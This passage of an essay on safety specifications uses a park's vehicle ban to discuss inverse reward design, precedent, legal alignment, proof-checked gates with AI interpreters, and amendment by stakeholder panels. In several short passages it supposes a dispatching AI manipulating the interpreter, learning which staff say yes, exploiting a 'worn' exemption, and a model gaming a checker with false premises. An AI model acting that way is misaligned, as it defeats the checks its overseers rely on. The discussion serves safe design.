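In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to calculate the purpose behind a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour and whose score the robot tries to maximise. Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind, and the robot later meets others. The paper therefore treats the written function as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had considered, not as the definition of what they want.

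Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand the remark "some of the apples are red." The remark is strictly true even if all of the apples are red, but a listener infers that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Let w̃ be the objective that the designers wrote, M̃ the situations they had in mind, and w\* what they actually want. Each possible course of behaviour ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the time it takes and the distance it covers on grass, and its true value is w\*ᵀφ(ξ). The model assumes that designers are more likely to write an objective if it leads to behaviour of high true value in those situations:

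$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

The expectation is over what a robot would do in M̃ if it pursued w̃. The number β represents how good the designers are at choosing an objective. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each thing they might want:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\; P(w^*)$$

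The experiment used a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the written objective literally could drive straight through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot could infer that an objective with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the designer's map, so its score for lava was unreliable. It then sampled objectives the designer might have meant and chose a path that did well even under the worst of them.

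These robots drove into lava less often than the literal ones. They still avoided it when they received only 50 numbers about each square, none of which specifically marked lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it had a good chance of mistaking some of the lava for a target. The park's inventory creates a similar difficulty when it describes an exoskeleton and a cart in the same words. The researchers supplied the written objectives themselves and left studies with human designers for later.

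The same calculation can be run for the cart. Suppose that the city banned vehicles either for safety or for quiet, and that the interpreter initially gives each purpose a probability of one half. The engineers could have limited mass, speed or noise. The machines they had in mind were trucks, motorcycles and mowers, and for those machines the three limits would have served the two purposes as follows (the scores are invented):

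| Rule the engineers could have written | Value if the city wants safety | Value if the city wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Mass limit | 8 | 8 |
| Speed limit | 10 | 4 |
| Noise limit | 4 | 10 |

With β = 0.5, the chance that engineers who want safety choose the mass limit is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{5}+e^{2}} \approx 0.26$$

For engineers who want quiet, the last two terms change places and the chance is again 0.26. The probability of safety, given that they did write a mass limit, is therefore

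$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.26}{0.5 \times 0.26 + 0.5 \times 0.26} = 0.5$$

If the rule's purpose is safety, that counts against the fast, silent cart; if it is quiet, that counts in the cart's favour. The interpreter has done the calculation correctly but is as undecided as before. Mass limits from a hundred more similar parks would not help, since each is equally likely under either purpose. An interpreter that started at 70% for safety would also end at 70%, so its verdict on the cart would depend on an initial guess that nobody at the city had approved.

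What the engineers could have written instead does carry information. Suppose they had no way to measure speed, so the choice was between mass and noise. Engineers who want safety now choose the mass limit with a probability of 0.88, and engineers who want quiet choose it with a probability of only 0.27, because a noise limit would have suited them better. The probability of safety rises to

$$\frac{0.88}{0.88+0.27} \approx 77\%$$

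The engineers could easily note down which other rules they considered and why they rejected them, and a later interpreter could use those notes when applying the rule to a new case.

Another way to break the tie is to ask for more rules. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate objective for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about a single true objective. The park's engineers could write one rule for the path past the playground, where some machines are fast but all are quiet, and another for the reading garden, where some are loud but all are slow. If they limit speed on the path and ignore noise in the garden, and each choice is four times as likely under safety as under quiet, the odds become 16 to 1 for safety, or about 94%. If they limit speed on the path and noise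 in the garden, the city probably wants both safety and quiet, but the interpreter can conclude this only if "both" was among the purposes it considered.

The list of possible purposes is a weak point of the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true objectives to come from a different set than the written ones, which helps because the park's formula can include only mass and power, whereas the city may care about noise. But somebody still has to supply the set of possible true objectives, so open texture can move from the definition of "vehicle" to the list of reasons for the ban. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect their method to work well unless the interpreter gives some initial probability to something close to the true objective. If the list contains only safety and quiet, the interpreter attaches no value to saving a life, and the cart with the defibrillator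 stays outside.

Planning for the worst case would at least keep the fast cart out, since one of the two purposes counts against it. But a robot that avoids whatever its designers did not foresee also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem. For the cart, asking the council one question about fast, silent machines would be more informative than any inference from the 30 kg limit.

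The method also assumes that there is a true objective to infer, which both later papers describe as something the designer knows implicitly. If the council has not settled its aim, as Hart would expect, the figure of one half does not describe the interpreter's ignorance of what the city wants, because the city has not yet decided.

Schauer explains that Fuller's "purpose" is the one a reasonable person might see the law as serving, which need not be limited to what the drafters had in mind. An interpreter who followed Fuller could refuse the cart to protect pedestrians, even if the minutes showed that the engineers had thought only about noise.

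### Going by earlier decisions

Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, argues that general legal rules get most of their content from being applied. A court decides a dispute about a phrase, later courts decide similar disputes by reference to earlier decisions, and eventually there are enough decisions for people to predict how a new case will go. He recommends that AI developers also use concrete cases to specify principles such as "fairness".

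The philosopher John Horty has worked out how such decisions can bind later ones. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain his model with the rule about the park. Each decision ranks the winning reasons above the losing ones. Suppose that last summer the staff refused a 28 kg electric scooter and recorded that its speed among pedestrians outweighed its quietness. The 25 kg cart is also fast and quiet, so the ranking requires them to refuse it. If the cart moved at walking pace and there were no other reason to refuse it, they would have to admit it. If the fast cart is carrying a defibrillator, that is a reason no earlier decision has weighed, so the staff may decide either way. Their decision then extends the ranking for later cases.

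This method can settle the case even though nobody has agreed on the ban's purpose. One council member may have wanted the scooter out to protect toddlers, and another because she dislikes commercial traffic in parks. Caputo borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that people can agree about a case for incompatible reasons, and he values precedent partly because it allows such disagreement. The scooter decision would also have broken the tie in the calculation above, since a city that wanted only quiet would have had no grounds for refusing the scooter.

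However, someone has to describe the reasons, and the descriptions have open texture too. The scooter did 25 km/h and the cart does 40, so "fast" fits both. It is less clear whether "fast" covers a machine that keeps pace with joggers. If the staff had written "faster than 20 km/h", the reason would be precise, but manufacturers would have a new threshold to stay under.

Following precedent can also spread mistakes. If a tired employee had admitted the scooter because it was quiet, the ranking would require her colleagues to admit the cart. Heydari and Leowald mention an example from maritime law. In 1992 a US appeals court held that a floating construction platform was not a vessel, and it later relied on that decision to rule that a dredge was not one either. The Supreme Court reversed the second decision in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel.

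Heydari and Leowald expect the doubtful area to shrink as decisions accumulate, which is plausible for machines that keep coming to the park. But five possible reasons for refusal and five for admission make 25 pairs to rank, and a sixth reason for admission adds five more, without counting combinations of reasons. New products bring new reasons, so the number of unranked pairs can grow even as staff decide cases.

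A new park has no decisions to follow. Caputo suggests that when people choose a principle, a language model could generate examples of how it applies, and the people could mark the ones that fit their understanding. The city could build a body of decisions this way before the gate opens. Nobody had tested the proposal when he made it, and he worries that models will mostly produce examples close to a word's core meaning, which are the ones the city needs least.

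### The case for an AI interpreter

Staff can answer only a limited number of questions, as Waymo's remote workers found during the power cut. The city might therefore ask an AI to interpret the rule in doubtful cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three uses of law for AI systems in general. The systems should comply with the content of the law, their designers should adapt legal methods of interpretation, and legal institutions such as agency and fiduciary duty can serve as models for controlling them.

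Kolt and colleagues start from the premise that any specification will sometimes be an incomplete guide. Law has long dealt with this problem through precedent, canons of construction and purposive reasoning. Experiments by He and colleagues, which tried such strategies on language models, give the argument some support. In Kolt and colleagues' example, a user asks an AI system whose instructions include "respect privacy" to unmask anonymous social media accounts. The system could look for similar earlier cases and consider what the instruction was meant to achieve. They add that the law has a public legitimacy that rules written inside a company lack.

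They also give a reason to worry about a gate with no interpreter. Legislators write many laws assuming that officials will enforce them only some of the time. A self-driving car that never broke a speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would upset practices that the public accepts. A human gatekeeper probably let plenty of harmless machines through, so if the city turns its old rule into a formula and enforces it every time, the rule becomes stricter even though no one decided that it should.

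In their survey, Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound for safe behaviour and say that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgements that some of its methods require. They leave open how to stop a system from obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. They also say that designers have to choose an interpretive method, with textualism and purposivism as options, but do not choose between them. A city that adopted legal alignment would therefore still have to tell its interpreter whether to follow the rule's wording and admit the cart or follow its purpose and refuse it.

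### What the certificate still covers

The main objection to putting an AI interpreter inside the gate is that nobody has verified it. If an opaque AI decides which machines count as vehicles, the certificate proves only that no vehicle enters if the AI classifies every machine correctly. If it assesses 2,000 doubtful machines a year and wrongly admits 1% of them, 20 vehicles enter the park each year with valid certificates.

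The gate already trusts unverified parts, such as the classifier that turns camera images into entries, but the interpreter's judgments are harder to check. Engineers can check a recorded mass against a scale, but they have no instrument that measures whether the city would want the cart in its park. The dispatching AI can also learn which arguments the interpreter accepts.

A more promising answer is to let the interpreter tighten the rule but never loosen it. Let safe(x) be the formula that the certificate proves, and let ok(x) be the interpreter's consent. The gate then uses

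$$\text{admit}(x) \iff \text{safe}(x) \wedge \text{ok}(x)$$

Whatever the interpreter does, every machine that enters satisfies safe(x). This holds even if the interpreter chooses at random or works for the owner of the carts. The guarantee survives in full, but the interpreter can correct only one kind of mistake:

| Machine | Verdict of the 30 kg formula | What the city would probably want | Can the interpreter correct it? |
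|---|---|---|---|
| Fast 25 kg cart | Admit | Refuse | Yes |
| Robotic mower with blades spinning among visitors | Admit | Refuse | Yes |
| Visitor's exoskeleton | Refuse | Admit | No |
| 35 kg cart with a defibrillator | Refuse | Admit | No |

The engineers can partly avoid this problem by starting from a looser formula. Suppose safe(x) means that a machine and its load carry at most 300 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, instead of the earlier 100. The exoskeleton has 120 joules and the powered wheelchair about 240, so the interpreter may admit both. The defibrillator cart also qualifies if its top speed is below about 15 km/h. The fast cart has 1,540 joules and stays out even if the interpreter has been fooled. However, the certificate now guarantees only that admitted machines stay within 300 joules. The higher the city sets the limit, the more cases it leaves to the interpreter's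 judgement, which the proof does not check.

The interpreter should be able to withhold permission for an action but not to redefine a term, because widening a definition to tighten one rule may loosen another. Suppose the city lets only vehicles use its ring road. An interpreter that calls the cart a "vehicle" to keep it out of the park also allows the cart onto the ring road, among lorries. This arrangement suits rules that only forbid things. If the specification also contains a duty, such as the deadline for a defibrillator, withholding permission can breach that duty.

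Heydari and Leowald propose verifying the structure of an argument and leaving its open-textured steps to judgement. A language model translates legal rules into a formal language based on Catala, and a small checker, independent of the model, tests the result. For calculations such as court deadlines, the checker can prove that the answer follows from the formalised rules. For questions of judgement, it proves that the argument contains every required step in the right order, with valid inferences between them.

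One example is the power of the US Congress to regulate interstate commerce. Part of the legal test has five factors, such as whether the activity is economic in nature. For each factor, the language model must enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral", with a written justification. The checker rejects an argument that skips a factor, takes the factors in the wrong order or gives answers that contradict the path it took through the test. The model must still judge whether growing a particular crop is economic.

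The park could require five such answers before anyone admits a doubtful machine, covering its speed near pedestrians, its noise, the visitor's need for it, the alternatives, and earlier decisions about similar machines. This would prevent some errors, such as admitting the cart because it is quiet without ever mentioning its speed.

A checker that tests only for completeness would not prevent a wrong answer. Five factors with three possible values each allow 243 combinations, and the checker would accept all of them, including one that marks every factor in the cart's favour. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that their design does not guarantee that the premises are true or that the formal version of the law is right, and they have not yet compared it with other legal AI systems. They also want to train the language model on the checker's verdicts, and they argue that the model cannot game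 this reward because the checker never rewards what it cannot certify. This seems right for deadlines, but for the park's five factors, a model could earn the reward with a complete and well-ordered argument whose premises are false.

The written justifications may also help less than hoped. Kolt and colleagues note that methods for explaining an AI system's outputs are often unreliable and fail to capture the actual reasons for them. If the dispatching AI persuades the interpreter to admit the cart, the interpreter could still write a sensible paragraph about each factor.

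The structure does give a reviewer a short list of things to check. A reviewer who receives only the verdict "admit" has to think through the whole case again. With the five answers, she can see that the interpreter marked a speed of 40 km/h beside a playground as "neutral", and she can overrule it without knowing how the model works.

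## Who settles the case and how the specification is amended

A reviewer who overrules the interpreter about the fast cart is deciding on the city's behalf, so somebody must have given her that authority. Residents approved the vehicle ban, but they had trucks and motorcycles in mind, so it isn't obvious that their approval covers a silent 25 kg cart that does 40 km/h.

Approval gives the text authority, so the gate should keep applying the 30 kg formula until someone entitled to change it does so. Approval is also evidence of what people want, but only in the cases they considered. If a resident voted for the ban after a debate about trucks, that vote is almost no evidence of what they want done about carts.

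### Three groups and one ban

Suppose three residents' groups backed the same text for the ban, one for pedestrian safety, one for quiet and one for clean air. The quiet and clean-air groups would let the cart in, because it is silent and has no exhaust, but the safety group would keep it out. Each group is faithful to its reason for supporting the ban, and there is no single purpose behind the text for an official to consult or infer.

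Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls such agreements "incompletely theorized". Some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others to keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein thinks a diverse society needs such agreements. One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for judges. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and they had no evidence that small differences in punishment deter crime. So they adopted no general theory and based the guidelines mainly on typical past sentences.

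The city might never have had a ban if it had insisted that the three groups first agree on a purpose. Loose wording also makes agreement easier. He and colleagues point out that when a statute has several possible meanings, each drafter can choose the one she prefers and vote for it.

The disagreement returns when a new case arises. Sunstein describes legislators who agree only that regulation must be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and who leave the details to people who were not parties to the agreement. In law, an agency or a court fills in those details, but a proof gate receives the agreed text with no one to do so. He et al. add that the writers of AI constitutions leave no counterpart to legislative history, the record of debates that courts sometimes consult. The city could easily have kept such a record by writing down each group's reason next to its approval. The reviewer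 would then know that the groups' reasons conflict over the cart, although she would still not know whose reason should prevail.

### Gaps in contracts and the power of a default

People who sign contracts have the same problem. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would set out what follows from every action in every situation. People can rarely write one, because they cannot think of every situation, some facts cannot be verified, and drafting costs money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". People who write safety specifications face the same limits, although a specification is not a reward function.

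Their example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. She walks round a vase placed in her path because she knows that courts, employers and custom supply the terms the contract omits. A robot rewarded only for each box will knock the vase over. Adding "avoid vases" would not be enough, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and delivering it would then matter more than the vase.

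Contracts can also be incomplete on purpose. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or to let a third party with better information fill the gap. The city could do the same by asking residents to approve, in one vote, both the 30 kg rule and a panel to decide cases the rule does not fit, such as an exoskeleton that residents had not imagined when they voted.

When a contract doesn't cover a case, somebody must have the authority to decide it. In the economic models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review, the parties' joint profit is highest when this authority goes to the party whose own decisions, among those the contract doesn't specify, affect that profit most. This rule is a poor guide for the park. Letting the cart company decide might maximise its joint profit with the city, but the rule doesn't account for harm to pedestrians hit by a cart, who are not parties to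 the contract.

If the city names nobody to settle the case, it has still chosen a default. According to a text on contract law at FindLaw, a court could refuse to enforce any contract with a gap, but this refusal would itself be a default rule. Under the 30 kg formula, the cart may enter the park until somebody intervenes. The engineers who chose 30 kg therefore settled the dispute against the safety group without knowing it existed. If they had chosen the 100-joule energy bound, they would have settled it in the group's favor.

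The default becomes even more powerful if all three groups must agree to any amendment. Under the 30 kg rule, the safety group proposes to exclude the cart, and either of the other groups can block the proposal. Under the energy bound, the other two propose to admit the cart, and the safety group blocks the proposal. The cart gets in only under the 30 kg rule, even though the groups have the same wishes and votes in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention more generally that an initial contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one.

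The city can reduce this power by putting a deadline on the default. A disputed machine could, for instance, stay out for at most 14 days while somebody decides. The city should still consider whom the wait affects, because two weeks without fast carts makes some parcels late, but a visitor in an exoskeleton may be kept out for her whole holiday.

### Four candidates

The times below are rough guesses for a city park:

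| Who decides | Time needed | Source of authority | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original stakeholders | Weeks or months | They approved the rule | They overlook people whom only the new case affects |
| A standing panel | Days | A mandate from the stakeholders | It drifts away from the people who appointed it |
| The developer | Hours | Its contract with the city | It prefers what is cheap or profitable |
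| A model that predicts the stakeholders' answers | Seconds | None of its own | It is least reliable on unfamiliar cases |

The original stakeholders have the best claim to authority, but consulting them again is slow. He et al. describe an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for an AI model. The participants submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. A city could do that once for a founding document, but not every time an unforeseen machine appears. The original groups may also be the wrong people to ask, because the visitor in the exoskeleton belongs to none of the three, although the decision affects her most.

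A developer can act the same afternoon, but Kolt and colleagues observe that companies already write most alignment policies themselves, and that key decisions often lack public input. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. It does not count the company in control as a stakeholder, and it likens systems that ignore everyone's input to an extreme form of dictatorship. The developer's speed is still useful in an emergency, so the city could let the developer block a dangerous machine for a week, but not admit one that the rule excludes.

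A predictive model would be faster still. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI that can predict how a community would judge an action. They distinguish this from learning individual preferences, because a community's norms come from how its members interact. If such a model worked well, it could settle hundreds of small cases that no panel has time for.

But a forecast of a vote, even a correct one, does not have the authority of a vote. The groups might also change their minds after meeting the visitor, and a forecast based on their earlier opinions would miss this. The model would be more useful for preparing the panel's agenda. It could list first the cases on which it predicts the groups will split, and staff could check a sample of the rest.

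A standing panel seems the best of the four for most cases. It can inspect the machine, hear the people concerned and give reasons, and its authority is sound if residents approved its mandate beforehand. It should have a seat for each group and at least one for people the groups do not represent, such as disabled visitors. If the original groups can remove its members once a year, they keep some control without having to judge each machine.

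### Combining the answers

Whoever decides also needs a method for combining conflicting opinions. Suppose a model correctly predicts all three groups' answers on the cart, and the safety group has 600 members, the quiet group 250 and the clean-air group 150. The cart gets in by 2 to 1 if each group has one vote, but stays out by 600 to 400 if each member has one. If the city wants to protect whichever group loses most, it should probably refuse the cart, since a fast cart worries the safety group more than a missing cart bothers the others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says such methods express different moral priorities. It argues that in high-stakes settings, a method may need to be justified by public participation or institutions as well as by good predictive performance.

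*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that many institutions settle disagreements by voting and wants researchers to develop comparable processes for AI. Voting on one machine at a time can go badly, though. Suppose that the panel considers three exceptions:

| Machine | Safety group | Quiet group | Clean-air group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, silent electric cart | Refuse | Admit | Admit | Admit |
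| Slow electric stage with loudspeakers | Admit | Refuse | Admit | Admit |
| Slow, quiet food truck with a smoky oven | Admit | Admit | Refuse | Admit |

Every group wins two votes out of three, and the park ends up with fast carts, loud music and smoke. If each group cares mainly about its own purpose, all three would have preferred no exceptions. Giving each group a veto would prevent this, but then the safety group alone could keep out every exoskeleton.

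A mixture of options can sometimes satisfy everyone. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies stakeholders who only answer "accept" or "reject" to a proposed deployment. The task is to find an option they all accept, possibly a random mixture of several systems, or to certify that none exists. Suppose the park's café needs 100 deliveries a week, by fast cart or noisy hand trolley. The carts cause two near misses per 100 deliveries, and the safety group accepts at most one near miss a week. The quiet group accepts at most 60 trolley deliveries a week. If 50 deliveries go by cart and 50 by trolley, both groups accept, and the clean-air group has no objection. If the quiet group accepted only 40 trolley deliveries, at least 60 would have to go by cart. The safety group's limit allows only 50, so no mixture would work. The panel would then need a new option, such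 as a cart that cannot exceed 6 km/h.

ARIA has paid for research on these questions. Dalrymple wrote in the original thesis that AI systems that reliably follow any specification carry a substantial risk that the specification will not reflect everyone it affects. In 2024, Dalrymple's programme offered £3.4m for work on the social side of the gatekeeper. It asked for ways to let stakeholders deliberate about safety specifications, quantitative bargaining solutions for irreconcilable differences between them, and tools to elicit "societal risk curves", which plot how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill. The nuclear and aviation industries already use such curves.

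ARIA chose six teams. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, works on aggregating safety preferences and produced *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent. Another, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on specifications that come out of public deliberation.

In her 2026 thesis, Ammann hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Most people never reflect on delivery carts, so a city could be tempted to rely on predictions of what they would endorse. But Ammann also asks which institutions can keep such systems accountable and open to challenge, and a resident can challenge a panel's reasons more easily than a prediction of what she would think on reflection.

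### Amending the rule for the exoskeleton

Suppose the panel lets the visitor in. The engineers must then turn a verdict about one exoskeleton into a rule the gate can apply to others.

Amendment begins with a record of the case, the verdict, the reason and any dissent. The record should include photographs and raw sensor readings, because a later reader could not tell from "powered, 32 kg" what made the case difficult. It should also include the options that the panel rejected. Ammann wants her programme's software to preserve dead ends along with successful changes. The reason for the verdict also affects how the amendment is worded. "She needs it to walk, and it moves at walking pace" suggests a different exemption from "it belongs to our loan desk".

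Next they change the definition. The simplest exemption is the "worn" condition, under which a machine is not a vehicle if a person is wearing it. The abstraction map then needs a way to set the new "worn" variable, such as a sensor in the straps. For the drone, the engineers would have changed the world model instead of the definition.

Before they adopt the exemption, they should look at everything it would newly admit, which is every machine that was a vehicle under the old definition but is not one under the new:

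$$\text{vehicle}_1(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{vehicle}_2(x) \iff \text{powered}(x) \wedge \text{mass}(x) > 30\ \text{kg} \wedge \text{worn}(x)$$

The panel has approved one member of this set, which also includes the courier's suit that runs at 30 km/h and a 150 kg construction suit. If the strap sensor reports "worn" whenever someone fastens a buckle, the set also includes a go-kart with a harness, and an AI with delivery targets could get its carts exempted by strapping a rider to each. The engineers therefore limit the exemption to worn machines that weigh at most 50 kg and cannot exceed 6 km/h.

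This excludes the courier, the construction suit and any fast kart. A 45 kg kart with a top speed of 6 km/h still gets in, but the panel may decide that it is much like a powered wheelchair and allow it. The slow suit with a loud compressor also gets in if it weighs under 50 kg. The quiet group's member will probably object, so the panel has to settle that case before it approves the text.

The engineers then rerun the old refusals. They can skip the admissions, because an exemption can turn a refusal into an admission but never the reverse. If the log has 12,000 decisions, 900 of them refusals, they rerun only the 900. None of those entries has a value for "worn", because the variable did not exist when they were logged, so somebody has to fill it in from the photographs. If 14 verdicts change, each is either an old mistake that the amendment corrects or a new mistake that it introduces,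 and the panel should look at all 14.

After that, they have to prove the certificates again. For the ban itself this is easy. Anything that is a vehicle under the new definition was also one under the old:

$$\text{vehicle}_2(x) \Rightarrow \text{vehicle}_1(x)$$

A proof that no old-style vehicle enters therefore also proves that no new-style vehicle enters.

Proofs that used the ban as a premise are harder. Suppose that the park has a footbridge that can carry 4,000 kg, and that a certificate allows 50 people on it at once. The proof assumed 75 kg per person, or 3,750 kg in total, since no heavy machine could be in the park with them. The exemption allows suits of up to 50 kg, so the proof now has to cover

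$$50 \times (75 + 50) = 6{,}250\ \text{kg}$$

The certificate no longer holds. The engineers must lower the limit to 32 people or keep suits off the bridge. They would miss this if they checked only the certificates about vehicles at the entrance, so they need a record of which proofs depend on which definitions. Ammann's thesis calls for incremental checking, in which adding a fact does not force the software to check everything again. But an amendment also removes an old fact, and every proof that relied on it must be checked again.

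Finally, they date the new version, and each certificate records the version it was proved against, so an investigator can judge each decision by the rule in force at the time. The change should take effect while the park is closed. If a later amendment instead banned fast carts from noon, a cart could leave the depot at 11:58 with a valid certificate and reach the entrance at 12:03, and the gate would have to check it again. With a review date, perhaps a year later, the panel would have to look at what the exemption has let in.

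### One exception or a new rule

The panel could instead have admitted only this visitor, in this exoskeleton, for this week. The gate can check a signed exception with an expiry date, and the definition of "vehicle" stays the same. If the panel is wrong, the mistake is limited to this one case instead of applying to every machine covered by an amendment.

Which is better depends partly on how often the case recurs. Suppose that each exception costs 5 in staff time. An amendment costs 300 once, plus an expected 1 per machine for wrong admissions. The amendment is cheaper after

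$$\frac{300}{5-1} = 75\ \text{machines}$$

The staff should keep granting exceptions if only three exoskeletons come each year, but if 40 come each summer, an amendment will save as much work as it took by some point in the second summer.

Exceptions also suit cases that people can recognise but not yet define, and cases where they need more evidence. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that when people in legal disputes disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The three groups may never agree on what the ban is for, but they might agree to let one cart in for a month at 10 km/h and count the near misses. If the safety group loses that vote, the decision covers only that cart, and the group can still argue for safety in the next case.

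A general change is better when people need to know the answer in advance. A visitor who travels an hour to the park should not have to depend on who is at the loan desk that day. A general change is also fairer if employees have been treating similar visitors differently, and safer if the dispatching AI has learned which employee says yes.

Exceptions can also add up. Suppose staff approve 40 visitors in 32 kg exoskeletons, one by one, for the same charity walk. Each approval is reasonable on its own, but if all 40 visitors stop on the footbridge at once, they weigh 4,280 kg together, and the bridge can carry only 4,000 kg. The gate therefore has to count the exceptions in force and include their total among the premises of its other certificates.
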